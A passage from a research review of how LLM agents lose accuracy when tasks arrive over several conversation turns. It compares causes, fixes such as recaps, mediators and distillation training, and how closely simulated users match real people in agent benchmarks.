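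The size of the drop depends on how researchers run the test. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment but 19 in the rerun by Jinnan Li and colleagues, on the same six tasks. The two reruns also gave different results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if Luna lost nothing on captions and summaries in Jinnan Li's study, its average loss on the other four tasks would be about 21 points. Chen and colleagues found a loss of almost 30 points on nearly the same instructions.

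Other tasks give smaller drops. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) splits up 750 questions that each require several facts, such as where a film's director was born. Ten models scored 17% lower when given the questions turn by turn, measured by how many words their answers shared with the correct one. The drop was 11.7% when the models could search documents using everything the user had said so far. This study did include a concatenated condition, in which the largest models, without documents, kept about 94% of their scores on the full questions.

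Whether spreading out a task appears to help or hurt a speech model can depend on the baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversations, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% turn by turn, which is 6.6 points higher than with the full instruction (70.0%) but 5 points lower than with the concatenated pieces (81.6%). The concatenated version is the better baseline because it uses the same wording as the turn-by-turn version. Compared with that baseline, all four commercial systems did worse turn by turn, although another system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in all three conditions.

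Before additional training, the models in *Found in Conversation* (2026) scored at least 31% lower when tasks were spread over several turns, but training recovered most of the loss. More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the drop, since *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) still found a severe one with the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does test some of them, on 72 bug-fixing tasks in which a simulated developer starts with an incomplete request and adds information over up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks after one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra had solved the most by the eighth (81.9%), so the best agent after one turn may not be the best after eight. Success should rise as the developer supplies more information.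 Because the benchmark has no matched control in which agents get everything at the start, it can't show whether they would have done better that way.

### When users change the request

So far the user has only added details. According to The Decoder, Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause larger drops. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested this with three kinds of change: revealing a new detail, revising an earlier one, and switching to a related task. For example, someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask the agent to book a table.

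The researchers build each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark question. They invent an earlier value for the user to correct, or an earlier task that leads naturally to the real one. The request always matches the original question by the last message, so they can score the agent with the original answer or software tests. In the main experiment, each kind of change happens twice, which makes seven user messages. Most of these messages come from templates and don't depend on the agent's replies, so an erratic simulated user can't explain the results.

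The four sources were 200 school arithmetic problems, 100 database questions, 100 difficult web-search questions and 50 software repairs. The table gives the percentage GPT-5.1 solved, followed by the percentage GPT-5.5 solved.

| What the user does | Arithmetic | Database | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full task in one message | 98.0 / 99.0 | 72 / 80 | 49 / 65 | 72 / 86 |
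| Reveals two details later | 97.0 / 96.0 | 72 / 76 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 80 |
| Revises two details | 96.5 / 97.0 | 72 / 77 | 47 / 61 | 62 / 90 |
| Switches task twice | 87.0 / 87.5 | 59 / 65 | 45 / 62 | 0 / 82 |
| Does all three, twice each | 82.0 / 80.5 | 66 / 71 | 34 / 57 | 0 / 80 |

With all three kinds of change, GPT-5.5's relative losses ranged from 7% on software repairs to 19% on arithmetic. GPT-5.1 lost 8% on database questions, 16% on arithmetic and 31% on search questions. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 58% on the search questions and Mistral Large 3 lost 71%, much more than the drops of up to roughly 30% that Tack and colleagues describe.

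GPT-5.1 scored zero on software repairs mostly because of the test's limits. Several agents used up the 100 tool calls allowed for each user message, mainly by exploring the code. DeepSeek V3.2 was allowed 200, and its score did not drop. GPT-5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of only three repairs, which could easily be chance.

The revisions alone give little support to Laban's prediction. Correcting two details lowered GPT-5.5's score by two points on arithmetic and three on database questions, but raised its software score. Switching tasks lowered its score by 11.5 points on arithmetic and 15 on database questions. On search questions, however, late details lowered its score by 19 points and switches by only three.

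GPT-5.5 also lost surprisingly little on arithmetic in this test when the user revealed details only late. It lost three points, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 on split arithmetic problems in Chen and colleagues' study. The smaller loss is probably partly because this test adds only two messages and opens with a clear task and at least one detail. The user in the snowball problem begins by asking when Jay will be ready, without giving any numbers. The test's main baseline is the original question rather than a concatenated version, so some of the three-point loss could come from rewording.

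Chen and colleagues compared conversations in which the user considers a change and accepts it with ones in which the user rejects it. In one problem, the user is buying four bags, suggests buying two instead, and then either accepts or drops the idea. Compared with a turn-by-turn conversation without this exchange, accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and 8.1 points when the user rejected it. But two harmless clarifications in the same place also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so some of the drop may come from the extra messages.

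The same proposals also lowered accuracy without a multi-turn conversation. When a single message contained the full task, the proposal and the decision, accuracy was 5.7 points lower for accepted changes and 7.5 points lower for rejected ones than when the message simply stated the final request. If a test combines proposed changes with several turns, the whole drop therefore can't be attributed to the conversation.

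### One task per conversation

Laban and Hayashi limited their experiment to English text and tasks with fairly definite answers, and every conversation eventually supplied all the necessary information. They argue that the experiment therefore probably understates how often agents get lost with real users. That may be right, but they also acknowledge that giving one small piece of information at a time can be unrealistic. Someone who starts with most of the details may see a smaller drop in performance.

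Each conversation in these studies contains a single task, except for the task switches and some *UserSWE* sessions with two linked bugs. Every message about Jay contributes to the same answer, so the agent never has to decide which task a new detail belongs to. A 39% drop on such problems doesn't indicate how much an agent's performance would fall if it worked on the snowball problem and a flight booking at the same time.

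The task switches studied by Tack and colleagues come closest, but the new task reuses details from the old one. The user also finishes describing each task before moving on and never returns to it. Only the last answer is scored, so an agent that got the first task completely wrong could still receive full marks.

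## What causes the gap between single-turn and conversational scores

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why agents do worse when they receive a task over several turns. More than one can be right, but each implies that different changes to the conversation should restore the score.

| Proposed cause | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The text outgrows the context window | Short conversations should show no loss |
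| The agent answers too early and then relies on its own answer | Deleting its earlier replies should help, even if the user's messages stay the same |
| The user's requests are ambiguous | Rearranging the same messages should not help, because the information isn't in them |
| The agent treats cancelled instructions as still in force | The loss should appear only when the user cancels something |
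| The test's own conversion changed the wording | The reworded task should be just as hard in a single message |

Context window limits can't explain the loss on Laban and Hayashi's short tasks. In *Found in Conversation*, five small models lost about a third of their scores on the arithmetic problems, even though the conversations averaged only 1,000 to 1,900 tokens. The limits may matter in longer conversations, as they probably did for Llama 3 in the LTM Benchmark.

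### Repeating what the user said

Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of reminding the agent. In the recap version, the user adds a final message that repeats every piece of the task. In the snowball version, each new message repeats all the earlier pieces. A convenient way to compare such fixes is the share of the loss that they recover:

share recovered = (score with the fix − turn-by-turn score) / (single-message score − turn-by-turn score).

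The next table gives average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, with the share recovered in brackets.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Turn by turn | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 (31%) | 66.5 (44%) |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 (18%) | 76.6 (52%) |

Laban and Hayashi say that snowballing recovers 15% to 20% of the loss. That figure matches the results for GPT-4o but understates the recovery for GPT-4o-mini. Recapping works better, but a real assistant can't use it as tested because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

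Some of the benefit may come from details that the agent had overlooked. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents with each message. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with only 8% each for the second and third messages.

Even with a recap, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower than in the concatenated version, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The final message contains the same pieces as the concatenated version, and the main difference is that a conversation comes before it. Something in that conversation must be lowering the scores, most likely what the agent itself wrote.

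### Removing the agent's earlier replies

Agents that answer early tend to score lower. Laban and Hayashi sorted their Python and arithmetic conversations by when the agent first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This correlation may not be causal, since agents may be more likely to guess early when they misunderstand the problem.

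Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *MAIGO*. They took finished conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, deleted all its earlier replies but kept the user's messages, and had it write the last reply again. The table compares the results with the model's scores on the full instruction. The shares are approximate because the scoring differed slightly.

| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them | Full instruction | Share recovered |
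|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 16.8 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 58% |
| School arithmetic | 60.2 | 78.0 | 89.1 | 62% |
| Python functions | 74.4 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 53% |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | 61.2 | 22% |

The Python result could be chance, but the other three are very unlikely to be. This model's own replies caused more than half of its loss on tool calls and arithmetic. The true share may be higher, because some user messages responded to the deleted replies and make less sense without them. Most of the loss on database queries must have another cause.

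A seventh task in the original study also suggests that multiple turns do most harm when the agent has to undo earlier work. Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate, two sentences at a time, and neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence leaves the existing translation intact, unlike a new fact about melting snowballs, which makes the previous answer wrong.

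Agents also seem to patch their old answers when they should start again. Answers grew longer with each attempt in three of the four tasks where Laban and Hayashi measured length. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer at the end of a conversation than when the model wrote them from the full instruction.

### Whether users leave too much unsaid

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, published in February 2026, attributes lower conversational scores to a mismatch between what users say and what models understand. It argues that guessing early is a reasonable response to a vague request, since developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. But the model guesses what a typical user would want, which leads it astray when the actual user wants something else.

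The study states this formally. If C is the conversation so far, I is the user's intent and R is the response, then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum covers every possible intent. P(R | I) reflects how well the model does a clearly stated task, and P(I | C) how well it works out which task the user means. If the user has left out something essential, the conversation is compatible with several intents. A larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants. The study concludes that neither scale nor better training can close the gap alone.

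Its proposed remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the agent to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message requests, using five examples of each type of task.

| Model | Turn by turn | With the mediator | Full instruction | Share recovered |
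|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |

(The published average for GPT-5.2 on full instructions is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

These gains are large, but they undermine the ambiguity theory. The mediator had only the conversation and some general rules, so it could not have supplied any facts that the user had left out. One rule was to collect the user's details and ignore the AI's responses. The agent then sees the rewritten request without its own earlier answers, so the mediator combines a recap with the deletion that Zheng and colleagues tested. Its success fits the premature-answer explanation at least as well as the ambiguity one.

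The theory also doesn't describe this benchmark well. The user has revealed every piece by the end of the conversation, so very little about their intent can still be uncertain.

The claim about scale is better supported by observation than by proof. *Intent Mismatch* notes that models of very different sizes had similar relative losses in the original experiment. (It gives the loss as about 60%, but that is roughly the share of their scores that the models kept.) In *Found in Conversation*, a model with 14 billion parameters lost only slightly less on arithmetic than one with 3 billion (32% versus 35%).

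Newer models lose much less, at least in programming. When Chen and colleagues spread Python tasks over several turns, the older Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B lost 20 and 32 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only three each. A model can therefore avoid nearly all of the loss without a mediator or any extra information from the user. These results don't prove that scale helps, because the newer models differ in training as well as size.

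The theory is right about users who actually leave something out. No model can deduce from "book the usual" which hotel a stranger prefers. A good agent can still ask, which changes what information the conversation contains.

### Instructions that no longer apply

Chen and colleagues identify another confusion, which they call "mentioned-as-in-effect". The agent treats something as a current requirement because it came up in the conversation, even though the user has since rejected or replaced it. This could explain why, in their benchmark Intent-Eval, proposed changes lowered accuracy even when the user rejected them.

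The gap does not arise because the changed tasks are harder. When a single message stated each task directly, eight models averaged 91.7% on the original tasks and 90.9% on the changed ones.

In two examples, models used the wrong value after the user proposed a change. In the first, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the question is how much more Jairus makes from 20 tasks. The user suggested raising his pay to $0.90, then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. In the second, the user raised a car payment from 20% of a pay cheque to 21% and confirmed the change, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20%.

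The researchers looked at conversations that a model got right without interruptions but wrong after a proposed change. Across ten models, when the change was rejected, the final reply contained the rejected detail in 446 of 748 failures (60%). When the change was accepted, the final reply contained the old detail in 201 of 649 failures (31%). These figures probably overstate how often confusing the old and new details caused the failure, because the check covered explanations and code comments as well as the answer. For example, a reply that mentioned a rejected price only to dismiss it would have counted.

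A more convincing test used longer conversations, adding either four pairs of clarifications or four suggestions that the user then rejected. Average accuracy across four models fell by 8.1 points with the clarifications and by 20.8 points with the rejected suggestions. Both versions had eight extra user messages, so the added length can't explain the difference between them.

Cancelled instructions can't explain the original gap, because Laban and Hayashi's users never cancelled anything. Most of the loss in Intent-Eval also came from spreading the task over several turns, not from proposed changes. But the two problems may share a cause, since an agent that relies on its own early guess, like one that follows a cancelled instruction, is treating something outdated as current.

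### When rewording does the damage

Rewording explains little of the loss in Laban and Hayashi's main results, but its share can be much larger elsewhere. Handa and Azad studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and they separated the two effects by splitting the total loss:

full − turn by turn = (full − concatenated) + (concatenated − turn by turn).

The first bracket is the loss from rewording, and the second is the loss from spreading the pieces over several messages. The table gives both in points out of 100, averaged over ten models, and a negative number means that scores rose. The search used everything the user had said so far.

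| Search method | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25, which matches words | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense retrieval, which compares meanings numerically | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which first extracts names from the question | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all seven methods | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

On average, then, rewording explains the whole loss for these systems. For example, one question asks who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the split version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the person married a man who starred in something, and finally names the programme. Words such as "someone" and "something" are poor search terms. BM25 found 46% of the relevant passages with the original questions but only 19% with the concatenated pieces. HippoRAG, which first uses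 a language model to pick out the names, found slightly more with the pieces than with the original questions.

A longer conversation gives the system more chances to answer correctly, because it searches again after each message and can answer several times, with only its best answer counting. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that conversation is harmless. When Handa and Azad compared conversations and single questions for which the system had found all the relevant passages, the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, evidently because the agent had trouble putting the evidence together.

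Recapping split the methods in a similar way, recovering between 92% and 123% of the loss for the three that first turn the question into names or keywords, but only 7% to 39% for the other four. The full recoveries are better than anything GPT-4o achieved with a recap in the original experiment. One possible reason is that these questions have short answers, so the agent has no long draft to get stuck on.

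A large drop in conversation is not inevitable. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.7 points lower in conversation than on full questions asked in a single turn, on average across the search methods. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on full questions but about the same in conversation. However, Gemma's results were less consistent in conversation, where the difference between its good and bad runs nearly doubled.

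### Training models to cope

If a model can already do a task given in one message, it can in principle be trained to match that performance in conversation, using its own single-message answers as the guide. *Found in Conversation* first trains the model on conversations in which the assistant holds off answering or asks for a missing detail until it has everything it needs. Two copies of the model then work on the same problem. The teacher copy receives all the information in one message, while the student receives it over a conversation that includes the student's own replies. Training adjusts the student so that, at each word of the final answer, its probabilities for the next word nearly match the teacher's.

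Zheng and colleagues also train the replies in the middle of the conversation. They compare each reply with what the model would probably have written if it had seen the user's messages but none of its own earlier replies.

| Training method and test | Model | Before | After | Single message, before training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Found in Conversation*, arithmetic | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 100% |
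| | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 100% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 78.7 | 85.0 | 76% |
| | OLMo-2 13B | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82.2 | 82% |
| | Phi-4 14B | 61.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 75% |
| Zheng and colleagues, average of four tasks | Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 66.1 | 79.3 | 50% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 75% |

The two methods' results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and only the first uses the concatenated pieces as its single-message baseline. The smallest model's full recovery also came with a drop in its score on the concatenated pieces, from 60.2 to 52.6.

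The stage that taught Llama 3.1 8B not to answer too early raised its score from 44.7 to 55.6, about 41% of the way to its single-message score. The rest of the gain came from learning to answer correctly at the end of a conversation. Premature answers are therefore a large part of the problem for this model, but a model that waits can still answer incorrectly.

Some of the improvement on other tasks has little to do with conversation. After brief extra training, Phi-4's score on calls to software tools rose from 29.9 to 89.0, well above the 74.5 it originally scored when given the full instruction. The training also corrected Phi-4's frequent mistakes with the strict output format that the test requires.

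Chen and colleagues adapted the teacher-and-student method to users who change their minds. They give the teacher the changed task if the user accepts the change and the original task if the user rejects it. Averaged over four models and the four versions of the conversations, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. It remained lowest for rejected changes, where it rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, no better than the 39.1% from ordinary training on correct answers.

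### What a recoverable gap means

*Found in Conversation* concludes that the gap is "behavioral rather than capability-bound", which is convincing for the models it trained. The teacher was the same model as the student, so it couldn't pass on any arithmetic skill the student lacked. On this view, a low conversational score reflects a habit, or perhaps just how a company set up its product, and shouldn't count as evidence that the model can't do the task.

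Laban and Hayashi take the opposite position on what to measure. They want models to handle several turns without help, because users get the model as it is. They advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to collect everything they have said and start a new one, but call this cumbersome. It also works only for people who notice that the answer is wrong.

Nobody has found a simple setting that eliminates the gap. When Laban and Hayashi minimized the randomness in GPT-4o's replies and the simulated user's messages, the difference between good and bad runs was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when the model received the full instruction in one turn. *Found in Conversation* tested four methods that need no training, including telling the model to wait and having a second model block early answers. They helped little, and some made things worse.

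A benchmark meant to predict users' experience should therefore count the drop in performance during conversation. Developers also need the single-message score to decide whether to train the model on the task or on handling the conversation. If a company adds a mediator to its product, the fair test is of the agent and mediator together, because customers never use the model alone.

Closing the gap on these benchmarks could also make an agent worse in ways they don't measure. The benchmarks give no credit for a useful provisional answer, so a model can score well by waiting until the user has given every detail. Someone asking for restaurant ideas may prefer a few quick suggestions to a series of questions. All the training studies used simulated users, which don't get impatient when an agent delays its answer.

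## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

To replace people in a benchmark, a user simulator should meet four conditions:

1. It follows the instructions for its role, including any to hold something back.
2. It talks and reacts as people do.
3. Agents succeed about as often with it as they do with people.
4. It puts agents in the same order as people would.

A simulator can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose two agents solve 70% and 60% of their tasks with people, but 85% and 75% with a simulator that is too helpful. The simulator overstates both success rates by 15 points but still ranks the agents correctly. If the extra help instead added five points to the stronger agent's rate and 20 to the weaker one's, they would score 75% and 80%, and the ranking would be wrong too. A simulator could also sound exactly like a customer and still accept bad work.

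### 451 people and 31 simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people in the United States. Three separate groups of them each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

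The researchers average six scores, each out of 100, into a User-Sim Index that measures how closely a simulator resembles people. The table compares the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, with people. People don't score 100 because their scores come from comparing the three groups with one another.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
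| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Success rates | 100 minus the calibration error, explained below | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

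The first four parts are built from simple counts. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 200 × 15.3/64.3, or about 48.

About two-thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style and ratings, neither of which necessarily affects whether the agent completes a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matched people on the success-rate part (91.4), but its overall index was only 61.9. The overall index is therefore a poor guide to choosing a simulator for a benchmark that reports only task success.

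GPT-4o behaved very differently from people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also hedged twice as often and changed its plan more than twice as often. In a task about returning an air purifier, the participant answered a request for details with just a name and postcode and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote complete, polite sentences and took three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The participant kept repeating that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else. The counts behind the "reaction to errors" score are cruder evidence than these examples, because they include frustrated words anywhere in the conversation, not only after the agent makes a mistake.

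Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic score counted as failures. Some may have missed a wrong change to an order, but the automatic score can't recognise an acceptable alternative.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents by being cooperative and volunteering information. That would explain the higher success rates, though they didn't test which behaviours caused them.

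### Calibration, dialect and age

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the user simulator. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then compared simulated customers with people on 18 of the tasks. To choose these, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks that the agent never solved, three that it solved once, and so on up to three that it solved every time. Simulated success on this subset is therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The right baseline for that result is the 50%, not the 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set, which has a larger share of easy tasks.

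An average can hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculate a calibration error:

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people on difficulty group i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 points. The gap was largest on the tasks that the agent never solved with the simulator, which it solved 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, its success rate with people was 39.0%. If the six groups have equal weight, these two contribute about 5.1 and 3.5 points to the total.

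The error was much larger for some users than for others. The table gives the agent's success rate for White speakers of Standard American English and for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with the calibration error in brackets.

| Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% (13.0) | 52.2% (11.3) | 52.1% (14.5) | 50.6% (11.7) |
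| AAVE | 41.0% (18.9) | 39.9% (21.6) | 33.4% (20.5) | 39.4% (20.3) |

The gap of about 11 points between the two dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups, and the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Still, a benchmark that used the standard simulator would have missed the gap because it would have reported one number for everyone. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

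### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues report that simulators inflate success. Seshadri and colleagues partly agree, reporting that simulators overstate success on moderately difficult tasks but understate it on the hardest ones.

If the six difficulty groups again have equal weight, the simulator must have matched or overstated people's success in practically every group except the hardest. People's success rates were 4.8 points lower than the simulator's on average, which adds up to 28.8 points over the six groups. But they were 30.8 points higher in the hardest group, so they must have been a total of 59.6 points lower across the other five, or about 12 points per group. The absolute gaps in those five groups add up to almost the same total (6 × 15.1 − 30.8 = 59.8), so people can have done at most marginally better than the simulator in any of them.

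The researchers defined the hardest group as tasks with a simulated success rate of zero, so the agent could only do as well or better with real people. Even a perfect simulator would therefore appear to underestimate the agent on these tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task then counts as impossible. The easiest group has the opposite bias, because the agent can only do as well or worse with real people.

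There is some evidence that these groups were unstable. When the researchers reran the simulator with instructions to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group. They attribute this to the prompt, but with only five runs per task, some of the movement is probably chance. Chance may not explain the whole gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent that solves a task 31% of the time would fail it five times in a row only about 16% of the time, but that group has just three tasks. The fix would be to rerun the simulator on the chosen tasks and use only the new results.

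Zhou and colleagues' comparison avoids most of this problem. Their overall success rates don't depend on sorting tasks, and for the calibration error they sort tasks by average success across all 31 simulators. Their evidence that simulators usually inflate success is therefore stronger than the evidence that simulators understate it on hard tasks.

Another weakness of both studies is that their participants were acting, so the results don't show how the agents would have done with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of them, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulators. Some participants may have missed a detail in their written instructions, whereas a real customer can be vague or impatient but usually knows which item to return. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conversations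 in which, according to GPT-5, the participant had played the role badly.

### Simulators that break their instructions

A simulator that doesn't follow its script can change the task. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested this with seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the simulator's private instructions into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria and later graded the conversations against them. The User Fidelity Score, the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion, ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4 mini to 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulator.

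The simulator broke its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations scored as successes. Usually it volunteered facts that the agent was supposed to ask for. In one telecom conversation, the customer gave a name and phone number in the first message, despite an explicit instruction to wait. Conversations with this fault had a success rate only 4.3 points lower on average, and the direction of the effect varied. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the simulator volunteered information, so it got the same score for doing less of the work the task was meant to test.

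This casts some doubt on the "easy mode" explanation. If volunteering facts hardly affects success, it probably isn't the main reason simulators inflate success rates, at least for an agent as capable as GPT-5.5. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the conversations with and without the fault included different tasks.

Rarer faults can have a much larger effect. When the simulator departed from its goal, for example by giving up early, success fell by 51.5 points on average.

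Agent success is also a poor indicator of whether a simulator behaved properly. With either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the simulator, the success rate on telecom tasks was 94.7%, but the simulators followed all their instructions in only 47.4% and 73.7% of conversations, respectively. The fidelity scores are imperfect too. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulator failed to carry out a required action on its phone, but the grader still passed 23 of them on every criterion. Jain and Sandhu also stress that following instructions doesn't make a simulator realistic. Many real customers, for example, give their name before anyone asks.

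### Whether the choice of simulator changes the ranking

Rankings matter most for a benchmark, but these three studies say almost nothing about them. They kept the agent fixed to isolate the effect of the user, so there were no agents to rank. (Zhou and colleagues did try a second agent, but only to check whether the simulators kept their order on the index.)

The best direct evidence comes from an appendix to *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training the language model of the same name. The report tested four agents on τ²-bench and changed only the version of Claude Sonnet that played the customer. Each score is an average over four attempts at every task.

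| Domain and agent | Sonnet 4 as customer | Sonnet 4.5 as customer | Sonnet 5 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Rufus-Air | 74.0 | 76.0 | 80.5 |
| Airline, GLM-4.5-Air | 69.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Airline, INTELLECT-3 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| Airline, Nemotron 3 Super | 78.5 | 75.5 | 86.0 |
| Retail, Rufus-Air | 69.1 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| Retail, GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Retail, INTELLECT-3 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
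| Retail, Nemotron 3 Super | 68.2 | 82.2 | 86.4 |

Changing the simulator changed some rankings, though not always by a meaningful amount. On airline tasks, Rufus-Air overtook Nemotron with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, but only by half a point, or one conversation out of 200. On retail tasks, INTELLECT-3 beat GLM by 11.4 points when Sonnet 4 was the customer and lost by 5.0 when Sonnet 5 was. GLM's 5-point lead could still be luck, but the swing of 16.4 points is about four standard errors, so the simulator clearly affected the comparison. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 raised GLM's score by 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3's by only 7.3, so subtracting the same amount from every agent's score can't correct for an easier simulator. On telecom tasks, where most of the gaps between agents were much wider, the order never changed.

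These results show that simulators can disagree with each other. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests whether they agree with people, using 351 real sessions in which users built things such as web apps and games with an agent. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by how satisfied each simulator seemed, then compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

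Kendall's τ measures how closely a simulator's ranking of the agents agrees with people's. It is the number of pairs of agents that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* did best with 0.67, which means that it disagreed with people about six pairs. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely overall but scored only 0.44, disagreeing about ten. The four-pair difference is small, but it gives no reason to think that the most realistic simulator ranks agents best.

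For example, in one pair of conversations, a simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent supplied the image files, and the other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect. Measures of how closely simulated users resemble people can also miss such faults. When the researchers created ten kinds of faulty simulated user, including one that approved broken work, the behavioural index from Zhou and colleagues detected none of them. However, human raters could pick out the altered conversation only 56% of the time.

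Research on search engines suggests that a simulated user must respond to the relevance of results to rank systems well. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), even simple statistical models of how people click ranked ten search systems well if they did this, while a simulated user that considered only the position of each result usually did no better than chance. *AutoSim* (2026) similarly credits its agreement with an official ranking to the language model's ability to judge relevance, and says that the persona mainly adds realism. Both studies compare their rankings with relevance judgements, not with the experiences of real users, so they are only indirect evidence about conversation. Still, a simulated customer probably has to notice whether the agent did a good job, and typing short messages won't help with that.

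### Possible remedies

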